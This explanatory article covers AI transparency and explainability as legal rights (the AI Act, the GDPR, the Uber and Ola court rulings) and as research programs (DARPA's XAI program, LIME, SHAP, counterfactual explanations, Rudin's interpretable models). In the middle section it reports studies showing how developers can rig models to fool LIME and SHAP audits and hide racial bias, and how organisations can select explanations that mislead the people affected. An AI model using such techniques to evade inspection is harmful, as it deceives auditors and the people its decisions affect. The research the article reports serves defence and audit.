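# Transparency, explainability and interpretability of AI as legal rights and as research programs

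## What lawmakers and researchers mean by these words

Transparency, explainability and interpretability all refer to the demand that someone be able to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does and why. The demand appears in data-protection statutes, credit law, political programs and the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It is also the subject of two research fields, both of which study models, the parts of AI systems that turn inputs into scores, predictions or text. Explainable AI (XAI) builds methods for describing why a model gave an output, usually in terms of its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computations inside a model that produce its behavior.

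Lawyers and researchers both use the words "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability", but their meanings only partly overlap. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue that this partial overlap causes much of the confusion about what AI systems must provide, and to whom. The answers to two practical questions depend on what the words mean. The first is whether anyone can yet explain a decision by a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The second is whether an organization can meet the wording of a law on explanations while the people affected learn nothing they can use.

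### One refusal, four questions

Suppose a woman applies to her city for housing benefit. Software scores her application for the risk that its details are wrong, a caseworker looks at the score, and the city turns her down. She writes back asking the city to explain the AI. She might want any of four things.

1. She may want notice that software played any part. One sentence in the refusal letter would do.
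2. She may want an account of how the system works in general: what data it reads, what it predicts, how often it errs, and what caseworkers do with the score. The city could write this once and send every applicant the same page.
3. She may want the grounds for her own refusal. Perhaps the city counted her brother's income as part of her household's. Once she knows that, she can reply that he moved out in March.
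4. She may want the computation, meaning the steps by which the model turned her entries into a score of, say, 0.81. An engineer hunting for a fault would want this too. Most applicants could do little with it.

She could get any one of these without the others. The city could publish the full model and still leave her guessing about her brother. If the income rule really decided the case, the caseworker could truthfully state the grounds without knowing anything about the computation. But if the caseworker refused her because the score was high, a truthful answer to the third question depends on the answer to the fourth.

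A disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish or hand over information about a system or its maker, usually in the form of notices and general accounts. A right to explanation is a person's claim to be told how or why an automated or AI-assisted decision about them came out as it did, so it mostly concerns individual decisions. Mechanistic interpretability is research into how a model works internally.

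People use the three popular words differently, so the words do not show which of the four requests is meant. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk guide from the US standards agency, uses transparency for "what happened" in a system, explainability for "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it did so and what the result means to the user. This puts the mechanism under explainability, whereas many researchers put it under interpretability. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten of 15 practitioners and academics took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and seven used explainability and interpretability interchangeably.

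Writers also disagree about which term is the broadest. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) places transparency and interpretability under explainability, while *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) treats explainability and interpretability as parts of transparency. Recital 27 of the Act, quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, uses "transparency" to cover traceability, explainability, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of its capabilities and limits, and informing affected persons of their rights. (A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as the city does here. The provider is the firm that developed the system, or had it developed, and supplies it.) The recital calls for "appropriate" explainability but doesn't specify how much is appropriate.

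The public understands these words even more loosely. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, a course page, gives two dictionary senses of "transparent": able to be seen through, and, of a process, open to inspection, free from secrets and justifiable. A politician who promises transparent AI may mean the second, while an engineer in the audience may think of the first.

### Why a system can be opaque

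Whether the city can answer the woman depends on why the system is opaque. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state withholds how a system works to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of training, since few people can read code or statistics. The third is complexity, which can prevent even experts with full access from understanding the system.

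That last kind comes from how engineers build modern AI. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Instead of writing rules for the network, engineers use a training procedure that repeatedly runs examples through it, measures the errors and adjusts the parameters to reduce them. The result is a long list of numbers, and no individual number has to correspond to an idea such as "household income". A language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given text, and it writes whole answers by repeating that step. Even an expert who has every parameter of such a model, which is everything there is to disclose, may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

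A law can end secrecy by ordering the city or its supplier to publish information or open the files to a court or an auditor, because the information already exists. It can only partly make up for a reader's lack of training. Legislators can require plain language or pay for expert help, but they cannot ensure that a reader understands. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also takes the reader into account, provisionally defining a black-box model as one whose decision process is opaque to some stakeholder, who may be a developer, a specialist in the subject or an ordinary user. Under this definition, scoring software that its programmer understands can still be a black box to a caseworker.

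When a system is too complex for anyone to explain, ordering an explanation does not help, but a legislature or a court can restrict the system's use. France's Constitutional Council did this in 2018, when it upheld a law allowing public authorities to take individual decisions by algorithm alone. It held that the authority must master the processing well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it handled her case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis of a decision. The same applies to an algorithm whose operating principles the authority must keep secret. *France* (Lanna, 2026) lists similar conditions for fully automated decisions today: full explanation, full control by the authority, and no sensitive data. Because these restrictions cover only purely automated decisions,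 they might not apply to the housing case, where a caseworker signed the refusal.

The AI Act takes a different approach. In response to the "opacity and complexity" of some systems, its recital 72, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* page, calls on designers to make high-risk systems that deployers can understand. How far designers can do this depends on the kind of model they use.

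### What researchers offer against complexity

The surest way to avoid the problem is to choose an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. The city might use a short table that gives an application two points for a missing payslip and three for a recent change of address, and manually check any application that scores above four. A caseworker or the applicant could work out the score on paper. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that high-stakes decisions should rest on models like this wherever possible. However, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, acknowledges that no such design is known for language models.

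The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the complex model's output afterwards, leaving the model unchanged. Tools such as LIME and SHAP list the inputs that weighed most. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change, for example that a second payslip would have brought the score below the threshold. Because a post-hoc explanation is produced outside the model's own calculation, it may misdescribe that calculation. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still sound plausible, and an applicant has no way to detect one.

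In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers repeatedly described models as interpretable without defining the term. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined, rather than that researchers shared a definition nobody had written down. He divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else we can learn from it.

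Lipton further divides transparency into three properties. A model has simulatability if a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether training can be proved to settle on a single solution. A model can have one of these properties and lack another, which is why Lipton rejected the common view that simple model types are inherently interpretable. No one can grasp a points table with ten thousand rows. Even a small model's weights can mislead. For example, the link between vaccination and flu risk may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes data on who is old, an infant or immunodeficient.

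Lipton also pointed out that humans have none of these forms of transparency. People explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. This is a fair objection to demanding more transparency from software than from a caseworker. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to justify their choices, often disguising racial or gender discrimination. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience could, deliberately or not, do the same on a large scale.

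Ten years later, the field still has no agreed meaning for these words, and Moshkovitz and colleagues report no consensus even on what counts as an explanation. They had a language model answer set questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 11% formally defined what the method was meant to achieve. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25. Moshkovitz and colleagues single out counterfactual explanations as having a precise goal, which is to find the smallest change in the input that alters the prediction.

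Mechanistic interpretability is more demanding than interpretability in an older sense, the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) contrasts the two and argues that AI safety needs the mechanistic kind. The boundaries of this term are blurred too. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it arose in work on vision models, while language researchers pursued similar aims largely unaware of it. Probing, which tests what information a network's internal values carry, predates the term and now often counts as mechanistic.

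Interpretability research has produced only partial results so far. One technique, circuit tracing, follows a language model's internal steps on a single prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this kind of analysis may find one real pathway behind a behavior and miss others that contribute, and that it scales poorly to large models and to behavior that unfolds over long outputs.

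### How a right differs from a research program

A legal right specifies who holds it, who owes them a duty, what they are owed, and what remedy they have if the duty is not met. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page shows the first three in one paragraph of the Act. The right belongs to a person whom a decision affects legally or in a similarly significant way, and who considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights adverse. The deployer that took the decision using the output of a listed high-risk system must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For a remedy, Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. Article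 86 does not mention the computation inside the model.

A research program has a question, a method and a measure of success. A researcher might ask which entries on the form drove the woman's score and change them one at a time to see how the score moves. To test the resulting list, the researcher could delete the top-ranked entries and check whether the score shifts more than it does when other entries are deleted. Researchers have no duty to give anyone an answer, and if the test fails, they can publish the failure as a finding. The city, however, must reply to this applicant whether or not researchers have found a reliable way to explain her score.

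A method can therefore succeed as research and still fail the applicant. A faithful printout might read "postcode 0.31, months at address −0.12", and she still wouldn't know what to dispute. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, cites evidence that XAI outputs suit developers but are alien to people without machine-learning experience. Tax lawyers also found them completely unlike the explanations they usually work with. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that a counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful but require the applicant to be a different age, which she can't change.

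The way researchers test makes such failures easy to miss. Of the same 617 papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a study with users. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and only three (8.8%) named regulatory compliance as a goal.

The right can also serve its purpose without anyone learning anything about the model, as when the letter says that the city counted her brother's income and she wins by proving that he has moved out. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) attributes this mismatch to a difference in purpose. Law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding somebody accountable, whereas XAI tends to treat it as an end in itself. On this view, computer scientists who call the legal duties infeasible are mistaking them for engineering instructions. The paper also notes that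 a justification can show why a decision was good without describing how the system reached it. For example, one can justify a self-driving car's decision to stop for a pedestrian by saying that it was the lawful and safe thing to do.

That defense of the law has limits. Brännström and colleagues treat transparency as a relation between a system and the legitimate questions of a particular person, and they insist that a question can be answered truthfully only if the system contains the information needed to answer it. If it doesn't, an XAI method will still produce an answer, but it will be an approximation at best and misleading at worst. Lipton had raised the same difficulty about the EU's then-new data-protection rules, asking how anyone could prove an explanation correct "and not merely appeasing". If the caseworker simply followed a score that nobody can trace, the city can still send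 the woman a clear and courteous letter about household income, and she will spend her appeal disputing a ground that did not decide her case.

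## The explainable-AI program and how its methods fared under test

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited research bids for a program called Explainable AI. The work ran from May 2017 to 2021. DARPA judged an explanation by how much it helped the person who read it. Over roughly the same years, other researchers tested whether the most popular explanation methods describe models correctly, which was not among DARPA's measures.

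### What DARPA asked for

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the program's manager, Gunning (2016), gave bidders six questions that a user should be able to answer: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. He had in mind users who work with the system, such as an analyst who searches video for suspicious activity or an operator who sends a drone on missions. The woman to whom the city refused housing benefit is in a different position, because she never chose the software and wants to contest its output.

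In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three strategies. Teams could alter neural networks to learn features people recognize, build models that are interpretable from the start, or infer a simpler approximation of a finished model by experimenting on it from outside. All three responded to what Gunning and Aha called an inherent tension, in which the most accurate methods seemed the least explainable. Gunning illustrated this tension with a chart he labeled "notional", meaning it plotted no measurements.

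DARPA listed five measures of an explanation's effectiveness:

- how clear and useful the user finds it
- how well the user understands the system and predicts what it will do
- whether the user performs the task better
- whether the user trusts the system when trust is warranted
- for extra credit, whether the user can find and correct errors.

Gunning and Aha accepted that no one could compute these measures automatically, so teams had to run experiments in which people worked with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and an ordinary system that could not explain itself. Faithfulness is not among the measures. The second comes closest, because a user who can predict a system's behavior has probably learned something true about it.

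### How the common methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, software that offers one way to explain a single output by experimenting on the model from outside.

1. It breaks the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a message or patches of a photograph.
2. It makes thousands of variants, each with a random selection of parts removed.
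3. It runs the model on every variant and records the outputs.
4. It gives more weight to variants that resemble the original.
5. It fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using only a handful of parts, and reports the weights.

In symbols, LIME looks for the explanation $g$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $z$ is a variant of it, and $z'$ lists which parts of $x$ are present in $z$. The model's output is $f(z)$, and $g(z')$ is the simple formula's estimate of that output. The function $\pi_x(z)$ weights $z$ by its closeness to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes the formula's complexity.

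Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a bad model. The model distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen, but LIME's lists showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers also acknowledged that if a model behaves irregularly even close to the input, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully.

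SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. Input $i$ receives the share

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f_S(x_S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs and $|F|$ is their number. $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $x_S$ is this person's values on those inputs. $f_S(x_S)$ is the expected output when only those values are known, so the bracket gives the change from also learning the value of $i$. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, and $0!$ equals 1. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before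 $i$. The formula therefore averages the contribution of $i$ over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

Suppose the city's model has two inputs and an average score of 0.40. Knowing only that the woman's payslip is missing raises the expected score to 0.60, knowing only that she moved recently raises it to 0.50, and knowing both gives her actual score of 0.81. The payslip adds 0.20 if revealed first and 0.31 if revealed second, so its share is the average of the two, 0.255. The move adds 0.10 if revealed first and 0.21 if revealed second, so its share is 0.155. The two shares add up to 0.41, the difference between the model's average score and hers.

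Lundberg and Lee proved that within this family of additive explanations, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME belongs to the same family, but its weights come from rules of thumb and can violate the first or third property.

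Even 20 inputs have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from samples instead of calculating them exactly. Most models also cannot run with missing inputs, so the software fills the gaps with values from other records. It commonly treats the inputs as independent, which can produce combinations that no real person has, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years at one address.

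A counterfactual search starts from the decision that the person wanted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the smallest change to her record that would have produced it, by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

$x$ is her record, $x'$ is the altered record, $f_w$ is the model with its trained parameters $w$ held fixed, and $y'$ is the output she wanted. The first term penalizes altered records that miss that output, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. In practice the software raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough. The second term measures how far the altered record is from hers:

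$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The sum runs over the inputs $k$, and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input $k$ typically varies among people in the data. A change of $1,000 in income counts as small if incomes vary a lot. This distance tends to favor changing only a few inputs, so the result is easier to explain in a letter.

Wachter and colleagues argued that a person can use a counterfactual statement without understanding the model, but that there are limits to what she can conclude from it. They trained a small network to predict law students' grades, and some counterfactuals for black students changed the student's race, which is evidence that race affected the score. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether race mattered, because it includes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. The same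 mathematics can find almost invisible changes to a photograph that make a network mislabel it, so a search for counterfactuals may return an altered record that couldn't describe a real person.

### Testing explanations against models

One way to test an explanation is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. In one test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer. In the other, they trained the network on shuffled labels, so that it could memorize its examples but only guess on new images. If a map stays the same after either change, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

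Two methods passed, GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the parameters were randomized. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of the network were randomized, the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so anyone judging by eye could have accepted the map.

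These failures depend partly on the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a later version that combines several objects, or parts of objects, in one image to make the relevant regions easier to tell apart. Guided Backpropagation passes that version. The original result still shows that a saliency map shouldn't be trusted just because it looks sensible.

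LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, which is that they run the model on artificial records that a dishonest developer can learn to recognize. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) took a classifier that decided purely by race and trained a detector to tell real records from artificial ones. Their rigged model used race for real records and a harmless input for artificial ones. They tried it on data about 6,172 Florida defendants scored by COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending.

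LIME now ranked the harmless input first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the researchers used two harmless inputs. On a German credit dataset, where the model decided by sex, the attack succeeded in 91% of cases against LIME and 85% against SHAP.

When models were rigged to fool SHAP, the detector sometimes misclassified real people as artificial records, so the models matched the original biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of real cases, depending on the dataset. Models rigged against LIME failed to fool SHAP, which suggests that an inspector should run both. Comparing outcomes by race would be even simpler, and it would reveal the bias because the rigged model still discriminates against real people. Wachter and colleagues had already judged that large-scale statistics are likely to uncover systematic bias better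 than explanations of individual decisions. Researchers are still trying to repair these tools, and *SHLIME* (2025) set out to foil this attack.

Attribution can mislead even when everyone is honest. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, if a model scores applicants only on how long they have lived at their current address, the Shapley value of that input is the applicant's score minus the average score. Two such models can have the same two scores even though a few more months at the address would raise the applicant's score in one and lower it in the other. SHAP would report the same value for both, so the applicant could not tell from it whether waiting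 would help. Someone with access to the model could find out by changing that entry and running the model again.

### Choosing among conflicting explanations

Using several explanation methods helps only if the user knows what to do when they conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

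The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$, their simplest measure takes the $k$ most important inputs in each and computes the fraction that appear in both:

$$\frac{|\mathrm{top}(E_a,k)\cap \mathrm{top}(E_b,k)|}{k}$$

A stricter measure counts a top-ranked input only if both methods give it the same rank. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1, meaning they gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top words. LIME and SHAP agreed much more closely on photographs, ranking patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, had a correlation of only 0.001 when ranking individual pixels. The researchers saw signs that disagreement grows with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model.

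The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME approximates the model near one record, whereas SHAP compares that record with a reference population, so both results can be correct answers to different questions. But the user needs to know which question matters. In 86% of responses to an online study by the same team, practitioners either applied an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. That would spare users the choice, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

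An organization that has to defend its decisions can exploit this freedom. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A developer debugging her own model wants the most informative explanation, whereas a bank that has refused a loan would prefer one the customer cannot use against it. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the reference population, and can also choose among models that make nearly the same decisions.

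Bordt and colleagues showed how much room explanation methods leave for choosing among explanations. On the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP gave different explanations for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast-cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels.

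They conclude from this that a complicated model's output generally has no single true reason, so an inspector cannot show that the bank chose the wrong one. Inspectors can rule out methods that ignore the model entirely, but they cannot rank the plausible ones that remain. An inspector with enough access to test the explanations properly would often do better to test the decisions themselves.

Their argument is weaker against an individual counterfactual, because anyone with access to the model can check whether it is true. But the bank can choose which true counterfactual to send. Out of a hundred, it could tell the customer that a higher income would have changed the decision and leave out the one about her postcode. The explanation would be accurate but give her no ground for an appeal.

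### Whether explanations help people decide

DARPA's measures concerned users, about whom its teams collected a good deal of evidence. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Gunning's successor, Turek, counts about 12,700 participants in the program's studies, 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and helped most when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse.

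In one of these studies, radiologists saw example scans that software had selected to show how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This was a success by DARPA's second measure because they had learned how the system behaved, though a patient would care more about an accurate diagnosis.

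Other results are also mixed. Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and could greatly improve a faulty one by removing misleading words. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. This seems to conflict with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI errs, although the effort of reading the explanations may account for part of the difference. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, a DARPA-funded team, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that people form "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often hold on to them.

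In a 2021 retrospective, the program's managers and its evaluator concluded that no universal solution exists, because a doctor, a patient and a review board need different explanations of the same diagnosis. They still regarded user studies as the best test, but said the field needed measures that developers could apply more easily. DARPA had dropped its plan to test all the teams on common problems in favor of a wider range of tasks, which makes the teams' results hard to compare. It had also ordered a computational model of how explanation works in people, but the psychology team produced only a descriptive one.

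The managers began by assuming that explainability reduces accuracy, but they ended with evidence that it can improve accuracy. In Turek's example, a network's accuracy at identifying birds rose from 82.3% to 85.0% when it checked whether it was using the right part of an image.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin rejects the assumed trade-off. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) relays the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's recent restatement of her basic logical objection to post-hoc explanation: if an explanation of a black box is always right, the box is no longer black, and if it is sometimes wrong, no one can rely on it. The second claim is too strong for debugging, where a hint that is usually right saves time, as LIME's did with the message headers. It is more convincing when a person gets one explanation of one decision and cannot check it.

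Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) use COMPAS as their main example in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The tool can require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in them have affected people's sentences. Yet it seems no more accurate than a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) that uses only a couple of inputs. They add that the news organization ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS that depended on race and wrongly inferred that COMPAS depended on race in the same way. How COMPAS itself depends on race remains unclear, whereas an investigator could have read this directly from the decision tree.

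Rudin explains the success of such small models with the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose error is close to the lowest achievable. For many datasets this set is large and contains very different models, and a larger set is more likely to include one that a person can follow. Interviewed in Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin says that she and her collaborators have since proved why this happens. When outcomes are noisy, as with loans or reoffending, the data cannot separate a simple model from a complex one, so the simple model performs as well.

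The Rashomon set also limits what we can learn from explaining any one model. An input that is crucial in one good model may be irrelevant in another that is just as accurate. If the city's model penalizes recent moves and an equally accurate model ignores them, the woman can fairly ask why the city chose the model that penalizes them. SHAP could be used to calculate how much the move added to her score, but not to find the reason for the city's choice.

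Rudin and colleagues admit that interpretable models can be harder to build, because the computation may be difficult and developers have to decide with experts what "interpretable" means for the task. In the interview, Rudin describes that work as an advantage. On a project to maintain New York's power grid, she got senseless repair suggestions from a black box. When she switched to simple models, engineers could read them and point out faults in the data, and accuracy rose above that of the black boxes. Kayser-Bril suggests that lawmakers could require interpretable models wherever they perform as well as black boxes, and sees the obstacle as commercial, since no one will pay for a short list of conditions that a clerk can apply in their head.

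Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables, where each column already has a meaning. Rudin and colleagues concede that neural networks have the advantage for images, sound and text, but argue that some image networks are interpretable without losing accuracy, such as those that compare a new picture with known cases. For text, they list networks suited to classifying inputs, whose internal parts correspond to separate concepts. Rudin accepts that no interpretable design is known for writing open-ended answers, as language models must.

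Post-hoc methods do not easily fill the gap. LIME and SHAP divide a single number among the inputs, but a language model's answer is text. An exact Shapley calculation over a 1,000-word case file would involve $2^{1000}$ subsets of words, and Krishna and colleagues found severe disagreement between explanation methods even on news texts that averaged about 44 words. The city could replace its risk score with a points table, but it would have no equivalent model to switch to if the caseworker had pasted the woman's file into a language model and asked whether to approve it.

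## A refused phone contract and the GDPR right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organizations use information about identifiable people and has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It restricts which decisions software may make alone and entitles people to information about those decisions. Its binding articles do not mention a right to an explanation, and lawyers argued for years about whether one existed anyway. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that this right exists, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

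### What the regulation provides

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the organization relies on a contract or consent, she must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

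An organization must tell people about its automated decisions when it collects data from them (Article 13) or obtains their data elsewhere (Article 14). People can also request this information (Article 15). In each case they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told what the processing is likely to mean for them. This applies "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 covers.

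Recital 71 of the GDPR lists safeguards for automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The recital is part of the regulation's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own. Article 22 also lists safeguards for automated decisions, but does not include a right to an explanation.

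### The dispute over whether the right exists

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation, allowing people to ask why an algorithm made a decision about them. They expected this to be hard for industry but saw it as an opportunity for computer scientists to design explainable algorithms.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in a 2017 paper that no such right exists in the GDPR. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text left it in the preamble. They also argued that an organization gives notice under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe the system in general, and that the same words in Article 15 should mean the same thing. On this reading, as Metikoš (2023) summarizes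 it in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Article 15 would not require anyone to explain how or why a particular decision came about. The woman refused housing benefit could ask how the city's scoring works, but not why she was turned down.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can use it. They argued that people need this information to exercise their other rights, especially the right to contest the decision, so the articles already contain a right to explanation, whether or not they use that term. Metikoš notes that several other scholars and the EU's data-protection authorities similarly argued that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

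Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would be much use even if it existed. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, also from 2017, they argued that most people lack the time and expertise to act on an explanation, and that the explanations machine learning can offer may not be the kind people need. They put more hope in duties that apply before a system harms anyone, such as impact assessments and certification. The courts have since largely sided with Selbst and Powles on what the regulation means. Whether Edwards and Veale were right depends on whether the people who won their cases received anything useful.

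### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were among the first to test the right in court. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam ordered Ola to give drivers the main criteria behind an automated decision and the role each one played. The court reasoned that drivers should be able to understand the criteria and check that the processing was correct and lawful (quoted in the legal blog EU Law Analysis, 2021).

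The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further on 4 April 2023, in three rulings on requests by a group of London drivers and their union. The drivers wanted to know how Uber's and Ola's software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. As Metikoš reports, the court granted most of the requests. The companies had to disclose the factors the software used and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets. The court replied that withholding all of the information was neither necessary nor proportionate, because they could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of it.

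However, the Amsterdam court held that Article 15 requires no explanation if a human played a meaningful part in the decision, even if the software's contribution was crucial. An employee who merely approves whatever the software recommends does not count. Metikoš criticizes this limit, arguing that the article's words "at least in those cases" can also cover partly automated decisions. Austria's data-protection authority had granted a request about such a decision in 2020.

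Human involvement was therefore central to one of the cases, in which Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber never spoke to the drivers or heard their side. It told the court that a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but it could not show that the team's work was much more than symbolic. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, records that three of the four drivers won. There was too little evidence that Uber had been wrong to reject the fourth driver's request.

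The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

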